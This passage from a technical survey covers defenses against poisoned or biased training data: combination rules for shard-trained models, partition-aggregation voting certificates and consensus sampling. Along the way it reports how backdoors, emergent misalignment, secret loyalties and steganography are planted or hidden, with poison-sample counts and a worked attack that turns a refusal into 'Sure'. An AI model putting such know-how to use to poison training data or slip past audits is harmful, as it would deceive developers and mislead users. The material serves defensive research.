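Those counts are less dramatic than they sound, because the teacher's own trait came first in about 25% of cases, compared with the 3% or so (one in 30) expected if the gains were random. The better evidence for a spillover among related traits is that transfer was stronger within groups than between them in all 30 settings Zhao and Zhong tested.

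This suggests a way for an unwanted preference to get past a combination rule. Zhao and Zhong didn't combine any models, so what follows is an inference from their results. Suppose one vendor's teacher loves emerald, another's loves olive, and each has its own shard. Both shard models may then also favor green. With invented numbers, the minimum rule gives:

| Favorite color | Base model | Model A | Model B | Minimum, rescaled |
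|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald | 2% | 10% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Olive | 2% | 2% | 10% | 2.2% |
| Green | 10% | 20% | 20% | 21.7% |
| All others | 86% | 68% | 68% | 73.9% |

The rule removes almost all of each vendor's own quirk but keeps the preference for green, which neither teacher had. That preference is unimportant, but two vendors whose models have different political enthusiasms might agree in the same way on some broader outlook. Counting how many sources carry a given trait would then understate the problem, since no single source carries that outlook.

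### Why filtering and dilution fall short

A developer could try a simpler remedy, such as cleaning the data or mixing in enough good data, but cleaning works only if there is something to find. Cloud and colleagues filtered out every explicit trace of the trait, and its effect remained. The data that Draganov and colleagues tested kept most of its effect despite 11 different data-level defenses. Egan and colleagues add that most proposed remedies, such as masking divergence tokens, require a developer to know the trait already.

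In a study cited by Betley and colleagues, emergent misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that diluting the insecure code can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1.

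Then they added a system prompt to request each answer as a Python string, which made the questions look a little like the training data. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned. At 90% insecure code, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%, so cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment. Some misalignment remained even at 5% insecure code.

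The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, the training data were recipes, and every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, the trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a person who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. The trained model did as well as the original on a standard truthfulness test, so that test did not reveal the misalignment either.

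Further training on good data had the same weakness. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, models first trained on insecure code passed the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers to code-like prompts. A developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the data is unlikely to guess this cue.

Assigning examples to shards at random also dilutes the insecure code, because it spreads the examples across the models. Every model may then pass the standard tests but misbehave on the same code-like prompts. The models could agree on those prompts, in which case a combination rule that relies on disagreement would not remove the misbehavior. With sharding by source, only one model trains on the insecure code, so the others don't learn a misbehavior from it that the cue could trigger. The developer doesn't need to know what the cue is.

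## A worked calculation: one source's mild preference under each combination rule

Sharding by source can confine an unwanted trait to one model, but the combined model may still show part of it. How much remains depends on the combination rule and on how common the affected answers already are. Two examples with invented numbers illustrate this.

In both cases, model 1 was trained on a source that model 2 was not. The source contains a novel, and model 1 gives one of its passages a probability of 0.5. Model 2 gives it 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Both models divide the rest of their probability among ordinary texts in the same proportions. The minimum rule gives the passage 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and all other texts a total of 0.5, so the passage's probability is 2⁻⁹⁹ after rescaling. The geometric rule gives it 2⁻⁵⁰, which is less than 1 in 10¹⁴. Plain averaging gives it 0.25, so a user would get the passage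 in a quarter of answers.

The source also favors a brand of running shoe. When users ask which of two brands to buy, model 1 picks brand A with probability 0.8, and model 2 picks it with probability 0.5. The combined model then picks A with probability

averaging: (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65

geometric rule: √(0.8 × 0.5) / (√(0.8 × 0.5) + √(0.2 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.667

minimum rule: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.714

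Both copyright rules keep more of the preference than averaging does. The minimum rule is the stricter of the two on the passage, and it keeps the most of the preference.

This happens because a preference for A also means a low probability for B, and the minimum rule preserves low probabilities from either model. It caps A at model 2's 0.5 but keeps model 1's 0.2 for B, and rescaling then gives most of the missing probability to A. Rescaling does no harm with the novel because the missing probability goes to thousands of ordinary texts, but here A is the main alternative to B.

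The three rules are all cases of the power mean, which raises each model's probability to a power r, averages the results and takes the r-th root. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies this family. Averaging is r = 1, the geometric mean is the limit at r = 0, and the minimum is the limit as r goes to minus infinity. The harmonic mean, at r = −1, gives A a probability of 0.683, so in this example A's probability keeps rising as r falls from 1 to minus infinity.

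They also prove that for any r from 0 to 1, the combined model gives every answer at least the geometric mean of its probabilities under the separate models. This can fail for r outside that range, and for negative r it fails where the models disagree. Here, the minimum rule gives brand B a probability of 0.286, which is below 0.316, the geometric mean of 0.2 and 0.5. So the minimum rule can also predict worse than the separate models do on average, at least for customers who really are better off with B.

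### A bound that holds exactly and protects little

The total variation distance between the two models on the brand question is 0.3, so the copyright theorem gives k ≤ −log₂(0.7), or about 0.51 bits. By the event bound, the combined model can pick A with probability at most 2^0.51 × 0.5 = 0.714. It picks A with exactly that probability, so the guarantee holds, but the model still picks A five times for every two times it picks B.

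A k of this size is nothing unusual, since Vyas and colleagues measured about the same average per token for their smaller language models.

No other combination rule can lower k either, so the minimum rule is the best possible by NAF's measure. If a distribution lies within k bits of both models, it gives each answer at most 2ᵏ times the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Summing over all answers gives 1 ≤ 2ᵏ × overlap, so k is at least −log₂(overlap). The minimum rule achieves this bound.

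The trouble is that this measure treats the two models alike, since either could be the one that has seen a protected work. Averaging scores worse on it, at 0.81 bits, because it gives B 0.35 where model 1 gives only 0.2. But it is closer to the unbiased model than the minimum rule is, at 0.38 bits against 0.51. For the passage the ranking by NAF is plainly the right one, since the averaged model is 98 bits away from model 2 and the minimum rule only 1 bit. (A developer who knew which model was unbiased would just use that one, of course.)

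### From rare answers to common ones

The brand question and the passage differ mainly in how likely the affected answer was to begin with. Suppose model 2 gives some answer a probability of e, and the source has raised this to e + d in model 1 at the expense of all other answers. The smaller probability is e for this answer, and the smaller probabilities for all the others add up to 1 − e − d. The total is 1 − d, so the minimum rule gives the answer

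e / (1 − d)

Averaging gives e + d/2. The minimum rule therefore does better than averaging when

e / (1 − d) < e + d/2

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and canceling gives e < (1 − d)/2, or equivalently e + d/2 < 1/2. So the minimum rule suppresses the source's influence more than averaging does if the averaged model would give the answer less than half the time, and less than averaging does if it would give the answer more than half the time.

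Under the minimum rule, the share of the increase that survives equals the answer's final probability. The rule raises the answer from e to e/(1 − d), an increase of d × e/(1 − d). Dividing this by the original increase, d, gives e/(1 − d). An answer that ends up at 2% therefore keeps 2% of its increase, and one that ends up at 71% keeps 71%. Averaging two models keeps half of the increase, whatever the final probability.

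The geometric rule averages the log odds if the other answers keep their proportions to each other. It has the same crossover point, and on either side of that point its result falls between those of the other two rules.

The table applies this to invented cases and to some measured ones. The figures for misaligned answers, owls and parks come from earlier sections. The figures for Claude come from *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), for which Parikh asked 102 language models to name or recommend brands. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers, and other companies' models named it in 15%.

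| Affected answer | Model 2 | Model 1 | Averaging | Geometric | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answer | 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.12% |
| Owl as favorite animal | 12% | 60% | 36% | 31% | 23% |
| Claude as best assistant | 15% | 92% | 53.5% | 59% | 65% |
| Parks, in the town budget | 30% | 50% | 40% | 39.6% | 37.5% |
| An even split after averaging | 45% | 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
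| Brand A | 50% | 80% | 65% | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| An answer that is already usual | 90% | 99% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 98.9% |

The minimum rule removes nearly the whole increase in misaligned answers, while averaging leaves half of it. For parks, the minimum rule barely improves on averaging. In the last row, it preserves almost everything learned from the source, because training on that source made the alternatives rare and the rule keeps them rare.

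In the Claude row, only 15% of the other companies' answers recommend Claude, but that is not rare enough to fall below the crossover, which the large increase puts at 11.5%. The minimum rule can therefore favor a strong preference more than averaging does, even when most unbiased answers go the other way.

The minimum rule's result depends on the total probability of recommending brand A, however many wordings share it. Suppose model 2 has 50 ways of recommending brand A, and the source has raised the probability of each from 1% to 1.6%. Their total probability rises from 50% to 80%. The derivation also holds for a group of answers that all rise while all the others fall, so the minimum rule gives the group 71.4%, as before, even though each wording is rare.

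### Staying close to every model

A developer could try to get the same effect by training one new model and penalizing it for moving away from any of the separate models. Narang and colleagues prove a lemma about such penalties. With two models q₁ and q₂ and a new model p, the penalty is

KL(p ‖ q₁) + KL(p ‖ q₂)

Let g be the distribution that the geometric rule produces, with normalizing constant Z. Writing out the logarithms turns the penalty into

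2 × KL(p ‖ g) + 2 log₂(1/Z)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero only if p equals g. So only the geometric rule's distribution minimizes the penalty. With the arguments in the other order, the plain average minimizes KL(q₁ ‖ p) + KL(q₂ ‖ p).

Neither the average nor the geometric rule lets an unaffected model block a change. If q₁ has raised an answer's probability by a factor of 1 + δ and q₂ has left it at its base value, the average raises it by a factor of 1 + δ/2 and the geometric rule by √(1 + δ)/Z. In the brand example, δ is 0.6, so the average raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.65 (a factor of 1.3), and the geometric rule raises it to about 0.67 (a factor of 1.33).

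Z is never above 1, so rescaling can only add to the increase. Narang and colleagues point out that the geometric rule doesn't always weaken the increase, and it can even amplify it. Suppose model 2 gives three brands 20%, 40% and 40%, and a source has taught model 1 to avoid the third, so that model 1 gives them 22%, 77% and 1%. The geometric rule then gives the first brand 25%, more than either model does, and the minimum rule gives it 33%.

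The geometric rule also gives a lot of influence to a model with extreme probabilities. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999, another gives them 0.5 each, and the pooled forecast is about 0.03 and 0.97. Similarly, if model 1 recommended shoe brand A 99.9% of the time and the other model recommended it half the time, the combined model would recommend it about 97% of the time. A single model can rule out an outcome completely only by giving it a probability of exactly zero, which language models hardly ever do.

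Narang and colleagues leave out the rest of the training objective to isolate the penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) puts a reward back in. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for straying from a reference model. With two equally weighted references, the exact solution is

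p(y | x) ∝ √(q₁(y | x) × q₂(y | x)) × exp(γ × r(x, y))

where r is the reward and γ sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. If both brands earn the same reward, the trained model picks A two thirds of the time, as the lemma predicts. To get back to an even split, the reward for B has to be higher by ln(2)/γ. Someone would have to build that into the reward, so this approach corrects the preference only if the developer, or the people who supply the feedback, already object to it.

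### Falling back on the base model

The base-relative minimum also uses each answer's probability in the base model, before fine-tuning. If every fine-tuned model raised that probability, the rule keeps the smallest increase, and if every one lowered it, the rule keeps the smallest decrease. Otherwise it uses the base probability. It then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Suppose the base model gave each brand a probability of 0.5. Model 1 raised A to 0.8 and lowered B to 0.2, while model 2 changed neither, so the rule returns both to 0.5. The ordinary minimum rule would undo the increase for A but not the decrease for B. If the base model gave the novel's passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, as model 2 did, the rule returns the passage to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as well.

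Narang and colleagues note that with two fine-tuned models, the rule amounts to taking the median of their probabilities and the base model's. The table shows the result for different base models, with the fine-tuned models' probabilities still at 0.8 and 0.5.

| Base model's probability of A | Combined model |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the preference was already in the base model. Model 1 didn't change it, and model 2's data corrected it. Because only one model made the correction, the rule undoes it. So the rule protects against what a source adds during fine-tuning, on the assumption that the base model's behavior is acceptable. Narang and colleagues recommend it only when that assumption holds.

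Real base models aren't neutral about brands. Parikh gave models at several stages of training a short list of brands and compared two of them, the one most models name first (such as Nike) and the one they tend to recommend (such as Brooks). Averaged over 26 product categories, the base models in three open model families already gave the recommended brand 54% to 63% of the two brands' combined probability. Preference optimization, a later stage that trains a model on which of two answers is better, added 11 to 24 percentage points. In one of the three, Tulu 3 8B, the share rose from 54% in the base model to 69% after preference optimization.

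Developers often fine-tune a model that has already been through preference training. The base-relative minimum would then restore roughly the 69%, which is not neutral.

Restoring base probabilities can also weaken what the sources agree on. In an example from Narang and colleagues, a base model gives three possible tokens 10%, 30% and 60%. Two fine-tuned models raise the first token to 50% and 38%, but each gives zero to a different one of the other two. The minimum rule gives the first token 100%, because the minimum for each of the others is zero. The base-relative minimum restores the other two to their base probabilities before rescaling, so the first token ends up at only 30%, less than in either fine-tuned model. If that token is part of a skill the developer wanted the model to learn, the combined model loses some of that skill.

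### One hundred answers

Suppose 100 users ask the brand question and the software draws each answer independently. The table gives the expected number of recommendations for A and the average evidence, in bits, that the answers come from a biased model rather than an even split.

| Rule | Memorized passage | Brand A | A in 100 answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 alone | 0.5 | 80% | 80 | 27.8 bits |
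| Averaging | 0.25 | 65% | 65 | 6.6 bits |
| Geometric | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 66.7% | 67 | 8.2 bits |
| Minimum | 2⁻⁹⁹ | 71.4% | 71 | 13.7 bits |
| Base-relative minimum | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 50% | 50 | 0 bits |

An unbiased model would have only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of recommending A at least 71 times in 100, so anyone who counted the recommendations would easily detect the bias. This is consistent with the NAF guarantee because, as Cohen showed, its allowance grows with every prompt. For 100 answers the allowance is 51 bits, and the combined model uses only a fraction of that.

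Applying the minimum rule to all 100 answers at once, as if they were one long buying guide, weakens the preference somewhat but does not remove it. Model 2 would almost never write a guide with 80 recommendations for A, and model 1 would almost never write one with 50. Their distributions overlap by only about 0.1%, mostly on guides with around 66 recommendations for A, which are about equally unlikely under both models. The minimum rule therefore produces guides with 66 on average, compared with 71 when it is applied to each answer separately, and k for the whole guide falls from 51 bits to less than 10. The remaining preference is about as strong as under the geometric rule, which gives 67 either way.

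These figures depend on the answers being independent. With greedy decoding, the averaging, geometric and minimum rules all recommend A every time, as CP-Fuse did with parks. If the 100 questions are near copies of each other, a chance quirk of one wording can affect many answers at once, so the same count is weaker evidence of a general preference.

### More models, and models that drift

The minimum rule compares worse with averaging and the geometric rule when there are more than two models. Suppose a developer buys data from ten vendors and only one of the ten models favors brand A, again at 80%, while the other nine are at 50%. Averaging now gives A 53%, and the geometric rule gives 53.5%, because the nine unaffected models dilute the biased one. The minimum rule still gives 71.4%, because the lowest probability is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. A single biased vendor can thus lower B's probability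 in the combined model, and adding unaffected vendors doesn't reduce the effect. The base-relative minimum again gives 50%, since the other nine models don't show the change.

This example assumes that fine-tuning left model 2's preference exactly unchanged, which would not be true of any real fine-tuned model. If model 2's own data had moved it to 55% for A, the base-relative minimum would keep the small preference both models share and give A 55%, while the minimum rule would give A 73%. If model 2's data had pushed it toward brand B as strongly as model 1's data pushed it toward A, the two preferences would cancel and every rule in the table would give an even split.

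## Voting among shard models against poisoned examples

Under the minimum rule, one biased model out of ten was enough to give brand A 71% of the recommendations. A majority vote limits each model to one vote, however extreme its probabilities are. Researchers developed this kind of voting as a defense against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to give a model a behavior its developer did not want. The method comes with a proof that up to a certain number of planted examples cannot change an answer.

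### One model, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes the basic method for classifiers, which are models that choose a label from a fixed list. It works as follows:

1. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns an example into a number, assigns each training example to a shard.
2. The developer trains one classifier on each shard.
3. For a new input, each classifier votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins.

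The formula may use only the example itself, so adding or removing one example can't move any other example to a different shard. An attacker who adds or removes an example therefore affects one shard and at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After k changes the lead has shrunk by at most 2k, so a lead of 2k + 1 votes leaves the winner at least one vote ahead. (Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the new version may belong in a different shard.)

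With 20 shards and two labels, this gives the following guarantees, or certificates.

| Votes for the winner and the runner-up | Lead | Changes the result is certain to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 14 and 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 17 and 3 | 14 | 6 |
| 20 and 0 | 20 | 9 |

Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to survive only nine changes, since a tenth could produce a tie. More shards allow larger certificates but leave each model less data to learn from. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 models that were right 77% of the time individually and 96% of the time as a group. For at least half of the test images, the group's answer was correct and certain to survive 448 changes. On CIFAR-10, whose small photographs are much harder to classify, 50 models reached 70% accuracy and a median certificate of nine changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56%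 and the median certificate to five.

The proof makes the very pessimistic assumption that one changed example gives the attacker full control of a shard's model. For attacks that change only labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates the worst case using information from inside the shard models. There may not be a much better method than voting, though. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the paper's conjecture about the limits of any defense is right and the shard models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

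Hashing spreads each source's examples over many shards, so a vendor with 200 bad examples would make the certificate useless. But the same proof works if the developer assigns each source to a single shard. With a lead of 2k + 1 votes, the prediction then stays the same despite k bad sources, even if they corrupt every example they supply.

Voting doesn't automatically remove a mild preference. In the example with ten vendors, brand A wins 57% of the votes if each model draws its vote at random from its own probabilities and a coin toss settles ties. That is better than the minimum rule's 71% but worse than averaging's 53%. The nine unaffected models are often nearly evenly split, so the biased model's vote often decides the result. A passage that only one of the ten models has memorized will almost never win, because the other nine vote for other text.

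### Why the proof fails for generated text

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapt the method to language models. If the models vote on each token as if it were a label, the certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same. If an attacker changes the third token, the models vote on the tenth with different text before it, and its certificate no longer applies. Voting on whole answers avoids this problem, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, the models will rarely write exactly the same answer, so no answer gets a clear lead.

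Classifier certificates also count any change in the output as a failure. That makes sense for the dose in a chemical procedure, where 2.2 grams instead of 2.3 could matter, but less so for cleaning advice that starts with "To" instead of "You". Someone reading that advice needs a guarantee that poisoned data can't make the model recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two properties, stability and validity. An answer is stable against k changes if no k changes to the training data could alter any of its first L tokens. It is valid against k changes if no k changes could make the models produce a particular harmful output.

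The stability certificate for the first L tokens is the smallest of the certificates for the individual tokens. It holds even though changing one token changes the text that later tokens depend on, because the first token to change always follows unchanged text, so its own certificate still applies. An attacker who can't exceed any of the L certificates therefore can't change any of the first L tokens.

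For validity, the developer adds the start of the harmful phrase to the prompt and calculates how many changes it would take for the phrase's next token to win, then repeats this for every token in the phrase. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest result. This is cautious, because an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to make every token win, so even the largest result would be a valid bound.

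### Targeted Partition Aggregation

The Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) algorithm calculates the smallest attack that would make a particular token win. Suppose 20 shard models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request. "Sorry" gets nine votes, "I" gets six, "Unfortunately" gets four and "Sure" gets one. The attacker's target is "Sure", because it would probably begin a harmful answer.

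1. The attacker takes votes from the leader and gives them to the target, until the leader is level with the runner-up. Here three votes move from "Sorry" to "Sure", and the count becomes 6, 6, 4 and 4.
2. The attacker then takes votes from both leaders in turn. One vote from each makes the count 5, 5, 4 and 6.
3. If the target still weren't ahead, the attacker would bring the leaders level with the next word and continue with all of them.
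4. The algorithm stops when the target has more votes than any other word. The number of votes moved is the smallest number of shards the attacker has to control.

"Sure" would have to gain five votes to win, so changing four examples cannot make the reply begin with it. The stability certificate for the same vote covers only one change, because "Sorry" leads "I" by three votes. An attacker who changed two examples could make "I" win, but the reply would probably still be a refusal, worded differently.

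Voting on every token is slow, because all the models have to vote before any of them can continue. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also let each model write a phrase of several tokens by itself and vote for the whole phrase, using the same arithmetic. Longer phrases need fewer rounds of voting, but small differences in wording split the votes. With phrases of five tokens, the validity certificates were about as strong as for single tokens. They were stronger later in the answer, where many of the models were giving the same standard refusal.

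Another version covers a batch of prompts together. A poisoned shard that changes the vote on one prompt may not change it on another, so an attacker with a fixed budget usually can't change the outcome on every prompt. This gives larger certificates, but they guarantee only the share of prompts that stay unaffected, so the attacker may still succeed on a particular prompt.

### Tool calls, preference training and an attack

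The strongest results are for agents, models that act by calling outside tools. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of tool calls into 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. They counted every valid tool call other than the chosen one as harmful. The median certificate was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is about the most that 500 shards allow. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A certificate protects whatever answer the ensemble gives, including the third of answers that were wrong.

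The certificates are much weaker for ordinary text. In a test of preference training, the researchers split a public dataset of human preferences into 20 shards. The table shows the average number of tokens the certificates cover for OLMo-1B. In a run-off, the models vote again between the two leading tokens.

| Certificate | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, simple vote | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
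| Stability, with a run-off | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Validity, one prompt at a time | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| Validity, a batch of prompts | 26.1 | 25.0 | 22.9 |

The guarantee for the eight stable tokens in the second row covers a single changed example. Two larger models gave similar figures. The certificates apply only to the prompt on which the models voted. If an attacker adds a hidden trigger to the prompt, the models vote again and may give a completely different result. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems their method doesn't solve by itself.

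They also tested the ensemble against a real attack. They altered about 10% of the preference data so that the preferred answers mentioned a chosen target, such as Tesla or Donald Trump, whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?" They measured how much more often the resulting model mentioned the target than a model trained on clean data did. For Trump on OLMo-1B, the increase was 35.7 percentage points with a single model and 1.49 with the 20-shard ensemble. The increase was smaller with the ensemble for all four targets on all three models, although one of the models resisted the attack fairly well even without the ensemble.

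No certificate covers this attack, since 10% of the data is far more than nine examples and every shard probably contained some of the poisoned data. A likely reason for the improvement is that voting suppresses any behavior that most models show less than half the time. Suppose each of 20 models independently votes for an answer with the same probability, and the answer needs at least 11 votes to win.

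| Chance that each model votes for the answer | Chance that the answer wins |
|---|---|
| 35% | 5% |
| 45% | 25% |
| 55% | 59% |
| 80% | 99.7% |

Voting almost eliminates a tendency that appears 35% of the time in every model, but makes one that appears 80% of the time nearly certain. The attack mostly produced tendencies below 50%, which voting reduces. Voting would strengthen a preference that most shard models show more than half the time.

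The improvement may also have another cause. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each shard model for only 250, so the shard models may have learned the attack less well. The test doesn't separate these explanations.

The main computational burden comes when the ensemble runs. On one graphics processor, a tool call took 0.3 seconds with a single model and 150 seconds with 500 models running one after another. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster because the models could share the rest of the computation, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples. Running all the models in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware.

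### How many documents would win a majority?

The certificates assume that one example can take over a shard's model, but in experiments it takes many more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data that included documents meant to teach them to write gibberish after a trigger. While 100 of these documents were too few, 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

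Fine-tuning took fewer. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German after a trigger from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The team fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, reducing a dataset from 100,000 examples to a shard of 5,000 lowers the number of poisoned examples needed by only about three. A smaller shard is therefore hardly easier to poison than the whole dataset, and the attacker has to pay nearly the full price for each one.

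This gives a rough estimate of what it would take to win 11 of 20 votes. It is an extrapolation, because these experiments poisoned single models, not ensembles.

| | One model | 11 shards the attacker can choose | Documents that fall into 20 shards at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted in pretraining | 250 | 2,750 | about 5,000 |
| Backdoor planted in fine-tuning | 50–90 | 550–990 | about 1,000–1,800 |

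With random assignment, the attacker has to supply nearly enough documents for all 20 shards to be sure of corrupting 11. Voting therefore multiplies the number of documents the attacker needs by 11 to 20. This protects against far more than the nine poisoned examples in the certificate, but someone who can plant 250 web pages can quite possibly plant 5,000. If the developer shards by source, the attacker has to corrupt 11 separate sources, and supplying more documents from one source doesn't help.

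The estimate could be several times too high or too low. The real threshold for pretraining lies between 100 and 250 documents, and changing the learning rate in fine-tuning moved the number needed from 20 to 90. The mix of clean and poisoned data can also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports on a model that learned to answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. In a dataset of fixed size, the backdoor worked best when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and the model then answered 58.7% of such prompts in German. It didn't work at all when every example was poisoned. A poisoned shard could therefore look harmless until the developer adds clean data to it.

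Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of English answers to German questions greatly reduced the language switching. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) found that backdoors planted in pretraining can survive full post-training on clean data and were stronger in larger models. Voting among fine-tuned models offers little protection against such a backdoor, because all 20 models inherit it from the base model.

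### Goals without a trigger phrase

Most of these attacks teach a model one specific response to one specific trigger, but an implanted goal can be much less specific. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe attacks ranging from a general political slant, through backdoors, to "secret loyalties", where a model covertly works for someone's interests in many different situations. They worry least about the political slant, since evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. They consider it unclear whether an attacker could create a sophisticated loyalty by poisoning pretraining data.

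Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes loyalties that need a password from those that operate all the time. Its example of a hidden goal is advancing a certain person's interests and passing the same loyalty on to other powerful AI systems. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a secret loyalty differs from a backdoor mainly in that the attacker chooses only the goal. The action that serves the goal depends on the situation, so the attacker doesn't have to fix the trigger or the harmful output in advance.

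Suppose a model is secretly loyal to a construction company. It might recommend the company when a city asks for a comparison of bids, leave a safety problem out of a summary, or suggest a contract term that favors the company. An honest model could reasonably give any of these answers. A developer who wanted a TPA certificate would have to list the harmful phrases in advance. The list wouldn't include "the second bid offers the best value", and if it did, the certificate would also protect against that recommendation when it was correct.

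A stability certificate doesn't need such a list, because it covers any change. But eight tokens are only the start of a sentence, and the biased recommendation may come hundreds of tokens later. Voting is much more useful when the models choose from a short list of options. In the tool-calling test, the certificate covered every alternative tool call, so nobody had to know what an attacker wanted. A city could also have the models vote on which bid to accept. The certificate would cover that choice, but not the reasons the models gave for it or a misleading summary that someone else relied on.

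Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version of such a loyalty. They define it as a measurable increase in the probability of outputs that favor a particular person or organization, but only under a certain condition. In their models, the condition was a user expressing extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on. The models encouraged that user but refused in similar conversations about other politicians. They gave this encouragement in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, although the wording varied between conversations.

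With the same training setup, a model learned a backdoor, a fixed response to a fixed phrase, from fewer than 1,000 examples, but the loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations, some of which taught the model when not to show it. The loyalty showed no clear downward trend as the poisoned data was diluted with ordinary conversations to about 3% of the total. This suggests that here too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

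If each shard needs 60,000 conversations, an attacker would need 660,000 to win 11 of 20 shards. This extrapolation is even rougher than the one for backdoors, since 60,000 was the size of the training set, not a measured minimum. But voting may well make a loyalty harder to implant than a backdoor, because that much data is harder to add unnoticed. In samples from the diluted datasets, a language model that rated conversations for suspicious content gave some of the poisoned ones its highest rating. Subliminal data could get past such a filter.

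## Consensus sampling: the copyright method applied to unsafe models

Voting works when models choose from a short list, but two models almost never write the same long answer. A developer can still compare the probabilities that the models assign to a given answer, whichever model wrote it. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) use these probabilities to apply the copyright method to misaligned models. They assume that some of the models are safe and make no assumption about the rest. If the models don't agree enough, the combined model abstains, returning no answer.

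Their main concern is harm that nobody can find by inspecting an output. One example is steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text or images. Another is a security hole that a model plants in otherwise good code. In a talk with the same title, Adam Kalai (2025) points out that an image model can compute how likely it was to produce a particular picture of a cat, whereas a person can't say how likely they were to draw exactly that cat. If one model gives the picture a far higher probability than another does, that is a warning sign even if the picture looks normal.

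### The algorithm

The developer has k models, assumes that s of them are safe, and chooses R, the maximum number of attempts. For each prompt, consensus sampling works as follows:

1. The software picks one of the k models at random, and that model writes an answer y.
2. Every model calculates its own probability of writing y.
3. The software averages the s lowest of these probabilities and divides the result by the average of all k.
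4. It returns y with a probability equal to this ratio. Otherwise it discards y and starts again.
5. After R failed attempts, it abstains.

Suppose k is 3 and s is 2, and the models give an answer probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1%. The two lowest average 1.5% and all three average 2%, so the software returns the answer with probability 1.5/2, or 75%. If one model gives an answer a probability of 90% and the other two give it practically none, this ratio is close to zero and the user will almost never see the answer.

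The parameter s sets how strict the rule is. At s = 1, accepted answers follow the minimum rule, so CP-Δ is a special case. At s = k, the ratio is always 1, and the method is plain averaging.

### Why the risk is at most R times that of the safest models

Let U be any set of unsafe answers. In one attempt, the software draws y with a probability equal to the average of all k models' probabilities, and then accepts it with the ratio from step 3. Multiplying the two cancels the average of all k. The chance that one attempt returns y is therefore

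low(y) = the average of the s lowest probabilities of y

With R attempts, the chance of returning y is at most R × low(y). For each answer, the s lowest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from any fixed group of s models, and that includes the s safest ones. Adding up over all answers in U gives

P(answer in U) ≤ R × (average of pᵢ(U) over the s safest models)

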